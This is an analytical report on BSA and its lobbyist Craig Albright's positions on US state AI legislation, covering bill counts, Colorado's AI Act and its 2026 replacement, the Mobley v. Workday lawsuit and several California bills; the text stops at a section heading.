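# Craig Albright and BSA on US State and Federal AI Legislation

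## Craig Albright, BSA and the count of state AI bills

Craig Albright is senior vice president for US government relations at BSA, a trade association of companies that sell software to other businesses. BSA went by BSA | The Software Alliance in 2023 and 2024 and has been the Business Software Alliance since. Albright has spoken for the association on artificial intelligence (AI) law since 2023. In that time, Congress has passed no general AI law, while state legislatures have taken up hundreds of AI bills a year. BSA wants rules for AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, with separate duties for the companies that build AI and the companies that use it. It also wants a federal law that would replace state laws on the issues it covers.

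Albright comes from the Detroit area and studied economics at Michigan State University. In BSA's staff profile *Craig Albright* (2024), he recalls working in the Michigan State Capitol as a student and helping to pass a drinking-water bill. He moved to Washington in 1997 and spent more than 12 years in government, nearly all of it on legislation. He was legislative director and chief of staff to Joe Knollenberg, a Republican congressman from Michigan, and chief of staff to Kay Granger, a Republican congresswoman from Texas. He also handled legislative affairs in the White House for President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney. He then spent four years at the World Bank Group as its special representative for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

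Albright joined BSA in March 2014 as vice president for legislative strategy. The Hill's *Software Alliance bulks up* described the appointment as one of the first major hires under Victoria Espinel, who had become chief executive the summer before. He now leads the team that lobbies Congress, the administration and all the states, according to his BSA biography.

BSA's membership explains much about its positions. BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), a letter that policy director Meghan Pensyl sent to a Colorado senator on May 6, 2026, lists 44 members, including Microsoft, OpenAI, the model developer Cohere, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Workday. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are not on the list, nor are Apple and Intel, which were members when Albright arrived. BSA represents some of the companies that build the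 most powerful models, but many more that put AI into products for business customers. Typically a member sells the tool and someone else uses it to make decisions.

State AI bills call the two sides of that sale developers and deployers. A developer is a company that creates an AI model or system. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system for its own purpose, such as a bank screening transactions for fraud. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws often define it by the computing power used to train it. Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law.

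### BSA's counts

BSA began publishing totals of state AI bills in September 2023. BSA (2023) reported that lawmakers had introduced more than 190 that year, 440 percent more than in all of 2022. The exact figure was 191 bills in 31 states, according to Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week*. That implies about 35 bills in 2022, so the percentage is large partly because the base was small. Fourteen of the 191 bills (7 percent) became law, and 15 percent passed at least one chamber.

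In its next count, five months later, BSA (2024) found 407 active bills as of February 7, 2024, including 211 introduced in January. BSA compared the 407 with the 67 bills introduced by the same date in 2023 and called it a 6.1-fold increase. That probably overstates the growth, because the 407 included bills carried over from the 2023 sessions. Comparing only January's 211 new bills with the 67 gives an increase of a little over threefold, which is still very large.

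BSA's *2025 State AI Wave Building After 700 Bills in 2024* (2024) reported almost 700 AI bills in 45 states for the year as of October 2024. Four of the other five states had no session that year, and Arkansas met but took up no AI bill. States enacted 113 of the bills. BSA described this as "just under 20 percent", but 113 out of 700 is about 16 percent. Another 77 bills had passed one chamber.

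BSA appears not to have published its own total for 2025 or 2026. The figures for those years come from other trackers, which count different things.

### What counts as an AI bill

BSA compiled its numbers from internal tracking and third-party legislative databases. The 2023 total included bills on particular uses of AI and on AI governance, as well as bills to set up task forces, inventory the AI that state agencies use, and regulate police use of AI. A bill creating a study committee therefore added as much to the total as a bill requiring every employer to test its hiring software.

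Deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video of real people, were the subject of 192 of the 407 bills in the February 2024 count, more than any other topic. Albright told Axios at the time that penalties for deepfakes were "the hot topic". These bills mostly punish people who make or spread fakes, and require little of companies that sell business software. Local industries also affected the count. Tennessee had 28 bills, the third most of any state, largely because its music industry was worried about AI and copyright.

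In October 2025, Albright told StateScoop that anything containing the term "AI" could count as AI legislation (*AI discourse hasn’t totally eclipsed data-privacy efforts, as some had worried*).

The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members come from industry, academia and civic groups, instead counts bills that could change what a private company that builds or uses AI has to do. Its report *The State of State AI* (2025) found 210 such bills in 42 states in 2025. The count excludes bills that mention AI only in passing and updates to criminal statutes, which include much of the deepfake legislation. It also excludes areas such as elections, housing and public education, where direct duties for AI companies are less likely. By publication, 20 of the 210 bills had become law or passed the legislature, with some bills in California and New York still awaiting a governor's decision.

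Organizations also differ on which AI bills they count as "private-sector." The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, counted 589 such bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Its 2025 count is nearly three times the Forum's.

MultiState.ai, a legislative tracking service, takes the broadest approach and the one closest to BSA's. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* recorded 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. Its 2024 totals are somewhat lower than BSA's, with a gap of dozens of bills, although both organizations were attempting roughly the same count.

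| Count | Period | Bills | Became law | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSA | 2023, to September | 191 | 14 | 7% |
| BSA | 2024, to October | almost 700 | 113 | about 16% |
| MultiState.ai | 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| MultiState.ai | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | 210 | 20, including bills awaiting signature | 10% |

Enacted laws are no easier to count than bills. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number for 2025 at roughly 100. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University counted 159, as its director reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2025) had already counted 219 by September. The totals differ almost entirely because the groups disagree about what qualifies as an AI law.

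Of the 144 laws MultiState.ai counted, 67 concern deepfakes, 27 impose no mandates, and 22 bind only government bodies. The other 28 impose specific mandates on private developers or deployers, and most of those are narrow, often covering a single profession or use. Those 28 laws amount to a little over 2 percent of the 1,208 bills introduced.

The count matters because opponents of state AI laws use it as an argument. In the spring of 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and others cited more than 1,000 state bills when they urged Congress to block state AI laws, Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reported. The Consumer Federation of America replied that most of the bills were not substantive or applied only to particular sectors. It cited Dean Ball, a technology policy official in the Trump White House, who had said that only a few dozen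 were real regulation. MultiState.ai's figures on enacted laws support the Federation's position, but they don't show whether 28 different mandates already burden a company operating nationwide, which depends on how much the mandates conflict.

### The privacy precedent

Albright discussed BSA's first count with reporters in September 2023. "We've seen this movie before," he said, comparing the rise in AI bills to "the privacy wave a few years ago" (Mitchell, 2023, *BSA Announces 440% Increase in State AI Legislation in 2023*).

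He was referring to comprehensive consumer privacy laws, which give people rights over the data that companies hold about them. Congress never passed one, but many states did. Nathan Lindfors of Engine, a nonprofit that works for startups, told StateScoop that the number of states with such laws had grown from about five to around 20 in two years, and that four of the first five laws were similar in outline. BSA has since put the number of state privacy laws at 21.

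Albright said that many national business groups had spent those years pushing without success for a federal privacy law while state laws multiplied, and that BSA would not repeat the mistake. "We're calling on [state] legislators to pass bills, we'll work with them," he said. BSA also kept pressing for a federal law.

BSA, a trade association, has a reason to ask state legislatures to regulate its members. If the states are going to act anyway, the first law to pass is likely to become the model for the rest, and a lobbyist would rather help draft that law than fight later copies of it. Albright came close to saying so in February 2024. He noted that some of the legislators behind state privacy laws now wanted to lead on high-risk AI, and he saw "an opportunity for a leading state to set the model for AI policy". In the same statement he called a strong national law the best way to give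 companies and their customers regulatory clarity.

### The forecast for 2025

In the headline of its October 2024 count, BSA predicted a wave of state AI legislation in 2025. Colorado had just enacted the first broad state law on AI risks, and legislatures that had not met in 2024, including Texas's, were due to return. BSA expected activity on every kind of AI bill but was watching high-risk uses most closely, "most notably in Connecticut, Texas, and California".

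This forecast was right about the number of bills. MultiState.ai's count nearly doubled, and lawmakers in every state introduced at least one bill. The number of laws enacted rose 45 percent, but the share of bills that passed fell.

The forecast was largely wrong about high-risk AI. Connecticut's bill passed the state senate only after its sponsor, James Maroney, removed the language on algorithmic discrimination, and it never reached a vote in the house. Texas did enact a law, but the final version dropped many of the original's private-sector mandates. California's new rules on automated decisions came from the state's privacy agency, which had proposed weakening them under pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom. Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's, but the governor vetoed it. Other such bills failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico. The Future of Privacy Forum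 found that no state passed a law as broad as Colorado's in 2025.

Albright noticed the change early, telling Pluribus News in May 2025 that "opponents of AI regulation have been emboldened after the last election" and that officials feared economic damage if they moved too fast. Events that spring support both points. Business groups and Republicans in Washington were pushing back hard, and a House committee had just proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The economic worry was also bipartisan. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, tried to delay his own state's law and signaled support for the moratorium. Albright's explanation leaves out a reason unrelated to the economy, which is that bills against algorithmic bias had become caught up in the conservative campaign against diversity programs.

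In October he told StateScoop that the rise in bills showed BSA had correctly predicted their volume. As for states actually passing the laws, he said, "that didn't happen in the way that it looked like it might". He had seen less action than expected on high-risk AI and more on transparency for frontier models, on which California and New York both enacted laws that year.

Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). By July 1, Brennen counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states, compared with 121 laws in 39 states at the same point in 2025. Fourteen of the new laws regulate companion chatbots, and Republican states passed more of these than Democratic states did. Illinois went further than California or New York on frontier models by requiring independent audits of certain large developers, according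 to Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026). Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado substantially cut back its own law.

The privacy comparison has therefore held up only in part. States moved before Congress, as Albright predicted, and BSA was still making that point in its May 2026 letter to Colorado. But about 20 states passed comprehensive privacy laws, while only one state enacted a comparable law on high-risk AI, and it has since narrowed that law. Privacy legislation had slowed by then too. No state passed a new comprehensive privacy law in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *As States Fail to Pass Consumer Privacy Laws, AI Rules* (2025), which cites the attention going to AI as a likely reason.

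## Duties for high-risk AI and the Colorado AI Act

Since 2023, BSA has sought a law that would apply only to high-risk AI, meaning AI that helps decide whether a person gets something important, such as a job, a loan, housing or health care. State bills call these "consequential decisions." The law would cover software that ranks job applicants but not software that forecasts a company's supply needs.

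In *White House Policy on AI*, BSA managing director Kate Goodloe (2023) asked Congress to require companies that develop or use high-risk AI to run a risk management program, conduct annual impact assessments of high-risk uses, and publicly certify that they have done both. An impact assessment is a company's documented review of what an AI system does, whom it could harm and how the company has reduced the harm. The risk management program is the ongoing process that includes these assessments and is meant to find and fix problems throughout a system's life. Goodloe wanted these programs to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

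BSA would divide the duties by role. A developer can describe the data it used to train a system. A deployer would assess how its staff use the system, whether anyone checks the output and what complaints come in, because it has that information.

BSA does not appear to have endorsed any state's bill on high-risk AI, but it has praised features of bills. Albright's most detailed praise was for one feature of Colorado's 2024 law.

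### Albright's argument on liability

In BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, published in December 2025, Albright argues that when AI causes harm, each company should be responsible for what it could control. He reasons that a developer can assess the risks of training a model, but the deployer is better placed to understand the risks of using it. If a law blurs these roles, he argues, one company can end up responsible for something another company did, and consumers are no safer.

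Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. Albright objects that this judges outcomes instead of conduct, when the outcome of using an AI system depends heavily on the deployer. He prefers a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and ideally a law that lists steps a company can take to meet it. Colorado's 2024 law listed such steps, and a company that took them was legally presumed to have used reasonable care. Albright also criticized "misguided efforts" to move states toward strict liability, but did not name a bill.

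The points about knowledge and control support dividing responsibility, but they don't rule out strict liability. A legislature could make each company strictly liable for its own part, so that the developer pays for a biased model and the deployer pays for misuse. To reject that approach, Albright would have to show that developers often can't prevent bias even when customers use a product as intended, or that making them pay anyway would do more harm than good. He doesn't argue either point in any detail.

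His analogy has the same gap. Albright writes that if a bakery undercooks pies made with eggs and its customers get sick, it wouldn't make sense to hold the egg vendor liable. But if the eggs were already contaminated when the vendor sold them, the vendor helped cause the illness, even though the bakery should still have cooked the pies properly. Under a duty of care, a court would ask whether the vendor had taken reasonable steps to keep its eggs safe. Under strict liability, the vendor could owe damages however careful it had been. If the eggs were sound, the vendor normally wouldn't be liable under either rule, because strict product liability generally requires a defect. So the analogy shows that a supplier shouldn't be liable for its customer's mistake, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't help choose a rule for cases where the supplier's product is defective.

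Cooking is also an easy way to make a contaminated egg safe, but an employer with a biased hiring tool has no precaution as reliable. The employer can have people review the rankings and, if it has the data, compare results across groups of applicants. It usually can't inspect the training data or redesign the model.

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic Senate majority leader who sponsored Colorado's 2024 law, made a similar point. TSS Colorado's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* reports that he told a Senate committee that deployers accused of discrimination may not know everything about the AI system they are buying. A rule that sends most claims to deployers could also benefit BSA's members, since it shifts risk from them to their customers.

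BSA replies that developers lack information too. It says they often don't know how a customer made a particular decision and can't reduce the risk of discrimination when the customer makes it. BSA also accepts that developers should have some duties, including testing. Its argument about missing information is a good answer for a single bad decision by a single customer, but it is much less convincing when the same flaw affects every customer, since the developer is then the company most likely to be able to find it.

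### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, a BSA member, raises this problem. In February 2023, Mobley, a job applicant, sued in federal court in California, alleging that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. The court decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)).

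In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, a group suit that people must opt into. The claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, even if no one intended it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin said common evidence could settle whether Workday's system had such an effect on applicants over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations.

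Several rulings have since gone against Workday. The company argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, a position two federal appeals courts have taken, HR Dive reported. Lin let the claims go ahead, and by July 2026 Workday had also failed to get permission for an immediate appeal (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In June she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed, operated and controlled the tools from California, according to MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026).

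Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin not to certify broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday's defense uses Albright's argument about control. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that customers turn on and configure the features, and recruiters decide whom to reject.

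Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, the applicants' accounts are weak evidence that the software hurt them. The similar results don't show that the software is fair, because employers turn down most applicants anyway. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data from discovery contain no ages. An impact assessment would have the same problem unless someone collected applicants' ages. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

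The case also weakens Albright's contrast between outcomes and conduct. An employer facing a disparate-impact claim can defend a practice by justifying it, but not merely by showing that it was careful, so employers already face a test based largely on outcomes. If their vendors faced only a duty of care, an employer could be liable for bias it didn't design, while the vendor avoided liability by showing that it had followed the listed steps.

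### The 2024 Act and the failed deal

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give deployers documentation of a system's intended uses, testing, data and risks. Deployers had to run risk management programs, conduct annual impact assessments, tell consumers about the decisions and let them appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

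Much of this matched what BSA had asked Congress to enact. But BSA seems to have wanted tighter definitions, lighter disclosure duties for developers and no requirement to report to the attorney general, judging by the changes it later requested or welcomed.

Polis signed the law with reservations. Within weeks he, the attorney general and the law's sponsors called for revisions, Michael Simon writes in *Colorado’s AI Act*. An attempt to amend the law failed in the 2025 regular session, so Polis put the subject on the agenda of a special session that August. Axios Denver counted more than 100 companies and organizations that had hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, SB25B-004.

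By Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez believed he had a deal to simplify disclosures, let consumers correct information about themselves and change how developers and deployers shared liability. That night he offered an amendment imposing joint and several liability without the bill's earlier safe harbor. Under joint and several liability, a person who wins a claim can collect the full amount from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. This differs from strict liability, under which reasonable care is not a defense.

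Rodriguez said the amendment still allowed individual liability if a developer could prove that it had done nothing wrong. The developer would have had the burden of proof, whereas Albright prefers a presumption in the company's favor once it has taken the listed steps. TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that tech industry leaders warned AI development would quickly leave Colorado because no other US jurisdiction had such a provision.

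The deal collapsed by Monday morning, although Rodriguez tried to withdraw the liability amendment. He cut the bill down to a delay, moving the 2024 Act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. On the Senate floor, he said that consumer groups, educators, labor and business had reached a compromise, and that the tech industry had decided overnight it would rather keep the 2024 law. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of that law, said the big tech companies "did not want any liability", according to Sara Wilson in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law*.

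Meghan Pensyl responded for BSA the same day in *Extension of CO AI Act Can Yield More Workable Law* (2025), calling the delay "a constructive step" and saying the proposed deal "fell short". She did not say which part fell short, but the liability amendment is the most likely reason, given what BSA wrote later. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was disappointed. He told StateScoop in *Colorado legislature approves delaying state AI act by five months* (2025) that Coloradans should not have to wait to learn how "opaque algorithms" affect decisions about their lives.

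### The xAI lawsuit

A working group of lawmakers, state officials and other interested parties began meeting that fall. It published a proposal on March 17, 2026, though its members said the draft needed more work (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026)).

On April 9, xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the 2024 Act on constitutional grounds. The US Justice Department, which a December 2025 executive order had directed to challenge state AI laws, filed its own complaint on April 24. It argued that the disclosure rules compelled speech and that the discrimination rules forced companies to take account of race and sex. An April 27 order recorded an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general. xAI would not seek an injunction until the state had finished its rules under the 2024 Act or any replacement, and the attorney general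 would not enforce the 2024 Act until 14 days after a ruling on the injunction request. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes the order as blocking enforcement, but the judge did not rule on the constitutional claims.

The agreement removed the immediate threat of enforcement but left the replacement law open to challenges, which McDermott expected from both xAI and the Justice Department.

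### What BSA got in SB 26-189

Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. Developers must give deployers documentation. Deployers must notify consumers in advance and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. Consumers can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

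| Provision | BSA's position | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management program | Sought it | Required for deployers | Dropped |
| Annual impact assessments | Sought them | Required for deployers | Dropped |
| Duty of care | Favored it | Applied to developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Disclosures to the attorney general | Welcomed their removal | Required | Dropped |
| Liability clause for discrimination claims | Opposed it | None | Divides fault between developer and deployer |
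| Ban on certain indemnity clauses | Opposed disrupting contracts | None | Included |

The law therefore dropped the two requirements at the center of BSA's 2023 proposal, along with the duty of care that Albright had praised five months earlier. In letters to two Senate committees on May 5 and 6, BSA welcomed the end of disclosures to the attorney general and the lighter documentation duties for developers. It again spoke favorably of a duty of care, but its specific requests were to drop the liability clause and narrow six definitions. It did not specifically ask the committees to restore impact assessments.

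Albright criticized the bill on May 4 in BSA's *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026). He called for "robust assessments" by developers and deployers, and said the bill would broaden the law's scope, disrupt existing contracts and hold developers responsible for decisions "outside of their control".

He was mostly right about scope. The 2024 Act covered systems that infer an output from their inputs, but the new definition also covers simpler software. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Rachel Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) gives the example of a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. The technology also no longer has to be a substantial factor in a decision, only more than a trivial one. BSA's letters were less persuasive on scope. They listed organizing files, filling in forms for later human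 review, forecasting supply problems and stopping cyberattacks as examples of harmless everyday AI, but the bill as introduced already seemed to exclude nearly all such uses.

The complaint about contracts is also valid. The law voids any clause that shields a developer or deployer from damages for its own part in a discriminatory decision. It applies to decisions made from January 2027 on, with no exception for contracts already in force. Companies can still buy insurance against such claims.

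Albright's charge about control is only partly fair. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer can be liable under state discrimination law only if the customer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, and the product materially influenced the decision. Courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The law creates no new joint and several liability, which was the proposal that broke the 2025 deal. A developer that sells a tool for ranking job applicants does control how the tool ranks them, even though the employer makes the final choice.

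BSA's better argument, which it made less clearly, is that developers can't know in advance how much testing is enough under the new law. The 2024 Act specified which steps would count as reasonable care. The new law divides liability by fault but no longer lists those steps.

BSA's objections made almost no difference to the text. None of the six definitions changed from the version introduced in the Colorado General Assembly, and the only change to the liability section was replacing "other law" with "existing law".

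Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the liability clause may bring back some of what the legislature removed. Because developers and deployers can no longer shift this liability by contract, both have a reason to test their systems and keep evidence that they were careful. If they do, liability will have encouraged the conduct that BSA wanted the law to require. But companies would choose their own tests and would not have to publish anything about them.

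Rodriguez had hoped for a different bill (The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2026). He blamed "massive amounts of money" for the end of his 2024 law (Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, 2026). The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of progressive and labor groups, was "cautiously optimistic" about the compromise. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a member of the coalition, said it would watch whether the disclosures protected workers, patients and consumers (News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*).

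## BSA's objections to four California bills

BSA objected to four California AI bills between 2024 and 2026. SB 1047 and SB 53 covered frontier models that might help cause a catastrophe. AB 1018 covered automated decisions, much like Colorado's 2024 law, and AB 412 covered copyrighted training data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, and the other two bills died in the state Senate. Pensyl signed BSA's letters on the two frontier bills, so those letters represent the association's position. Albright wrote against the other two bills under his own name.

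### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times as many as any existing model had used, according to the staff analysis *SB 1047* (2024) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable.

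In an April 1 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, BSA (2024) proposed replacing rules for large models with rules on high-risk AI much like those it had sought from Congress. With that change, BSA would support enforcement by the attorney general alone. It also wanted to delete a requirement that developers report safety incidents within 72 hours.

These changes would have turned SB 1047 into a different bill. Assessing a hiring tool does not stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen. BSA argued that a model's risks depend on how people use it, since the same model might support a hospital or suggest a recipe, and that the deployer is often better placed than the developer to reduce them. That argument works when the deployer is a bank, but when the person using the model is the attacker, the developer may be the only company able to prevent the harm.

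By the time of its June 11 letter to the Assembly's privacy committee, BSA's member list included two model developers missing from the April one, OpenAI and Cohere. BSA (2024) now called the bill an "extremely prescriptive and complex regulatory regime" that might eliminate frontier development in California. Its main objections were:

- Developers could escape most duties only by giving reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability, even after other people modified it.
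- Developers would be responsible for versions of their models that other companies made.
- The definition of a safety incident was so broad that a company would have to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.
- A new division in the Department of Technology, which had little experience regulating companies, would issue binding guidance.
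- Executives would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and describe how their safeguards might fail, which could help attackers.

BSA also complained that SB 1047 went far beyond the European Union's AI Act. That comparison is hard to reconcile with BSA's main argument, because the EU law also singles out models by computing power, with a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

The committee's analysts replied that the requirements were "not onerous". They applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and the risk assessments resembled ones that developers already claimed to carry out. But the analysts accepted several criticisms. They agreed that asking for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist was confusing, and proposed removing the exemption. They also proposed moving the new division out of the Department of Technology and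 limiting the shutdown duty to copies a developer controlled. Not all the changes helped BSA's members, because removing the exemption would have required every developer of a covered model to comply, and the committee made outside audits mandatory from 2028.

The analysis also contained the best evidence for BSA's point about modified models. The original developer would remain responsible for a copy that someone else had fine-tuned (trained further on new data), unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. Yet OpenAI had reported that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 training examples. Another company could therefore alter a model with very little fine-tuning, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The analysts doubted that any developer could guarantee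 safety across that range, although the bill required only reasonable safeguards.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In a message that partly matched BSA's argument, he objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, which BSA had not argued, and said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The California Chamber of Commerce had also urged lawmakers to regulate uses instead of the technology, so the veto is weak evidence of BSA's influence.

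### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener drew on the group's June 2025 report for SB 53. The new bill relied mostly on disclosure. The version BSA wrote to oppose on August 21, 2025, would have required large developers to publish and follow a safety protocol, report critical incidents and, from 2030, hire auditors to check their compliance with the protocol.

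| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, August 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2030 | Dropped |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same, for fewer kinds of incident |
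| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

BSA (2025) again described "an extremely prescriptive and complex regulatory regime" in objecting to SB 53. It said the bill risked stifling frontier development, but dropped the earlier phrase "if not eliminating". It also reused the examples of recipes and emails and the passage on the clerical error. That passage still contained SB 1047's terms "covered model" and "AI safety incident", which SB 53 did not use.

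"Extremely prescriptive" is a poor description of SB 53. The August version was detailed about disclosure, listing ten things a protocol had to contain, but it let developers choose their own tests, risk thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic, which is not a BSA member, supported the bill for this reason, contrasting its disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic added that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind had adopted approaches similar to its own. OpenAI and Microsoft are BSA members, so BSA was opposing rules that resembled what some of its members already did. Anthropic also had an interest in the law, which would place little burden on it and hold its competitors to the same practices.

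BSA's narrower complaints were better. The August bill made any unauthorized access to a model's weights reportable, even if it caused no harm, so the clerical-error example was still accurate. Publishing details of safeguards could help attackers. It is also hard to say when a model "materially" contributes to a disaster.

Amendments on September 5 addressed much of this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they dropped the audits, limited reportable access to cases that led to death or injury, and simplified what developers had to disclose. Developers could redact what they published to protect security and trade secrets. The committee said the changes addressed "opposition concerns" but did not credit any one group. The bill kept the word "materially" and its focus on the most powerful models.

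Unlike BSA, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for SB 53 to also cover powerful models from smaller developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. BSA considered regulating models as such the wrong approach. Newsom signed the bill that month, and BSA has since proposed a federal frontier law that resembles it.

### AB 1018

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 was much more relevant to the business of most BSA members. The bill would have required developers of automated decision systems to test them for accuracy and bias. Deployers would have had to tell people when a system helped make an important decision about them, explain its role, and let them correct errors and appeal.

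The sponsors were the union SEIU California and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* (2025), they pointed to lending models that were twice as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances, and to a health care system that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Bauer-Kahan argued that people had a right to know about systems whose role in these decisions was hidden from them. The privacy group EPIC joined 48 organizations in a letter of support, according to EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems Passes California* (2025).

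At a hearing on July 15, 2025, Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove people's right to opt out of automated decisions, drop audits of deployers and delay audits of developers until 2030. The next day Albright said the changes were "not sufficient" (BSA (2025)). In August he explained why with four objections in BSA's *Reverse Course on AB 1018*.

#### Scope and the map directions

Albright claimed that the bill could cover the routes a mapping app recommends, because they might affect the "quality" of a person's transportation. The April text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025) gave this claim some support. It covered decisions that materially affect the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of certain services, and listed transportation as an essential utility. It also covered software that assists a human decision by issuing a recommendation, and a suggested route is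 a recommendation that can affect the quality of a trip.

A court would probably have rejected that reading. The effect had to be material, and transportation was listed as an essential utility alongside water and electricity, so it probably meant access to transportation, not a choice between two streets. The duties also make no sense for a map, since a driver can ignore a suggested route and has no decision to appeal. But the drafting was loose, and Bauer-Kahan later tightened it. The August 2026 text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), no longer mentioned transportation and applied only to systems that use personal information to evaluate a person or predict something about them.

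The State Water Resources Control Board called the bill vague and ambiguous and said it could cost the board millions of dollars, according to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*. Albright cited the board's criticism on LinkedIn, writing, "See what the California State Water Board has to say," as reported by Mitchell (2025) in *BSA Highlights Issues With CA AB 1018*. The board was not neutral, since it would have had to comply with the bill, but it did not sell software. The Judicial Council of California (2025), which makes policy for the state's courts, also opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

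#### The five companies

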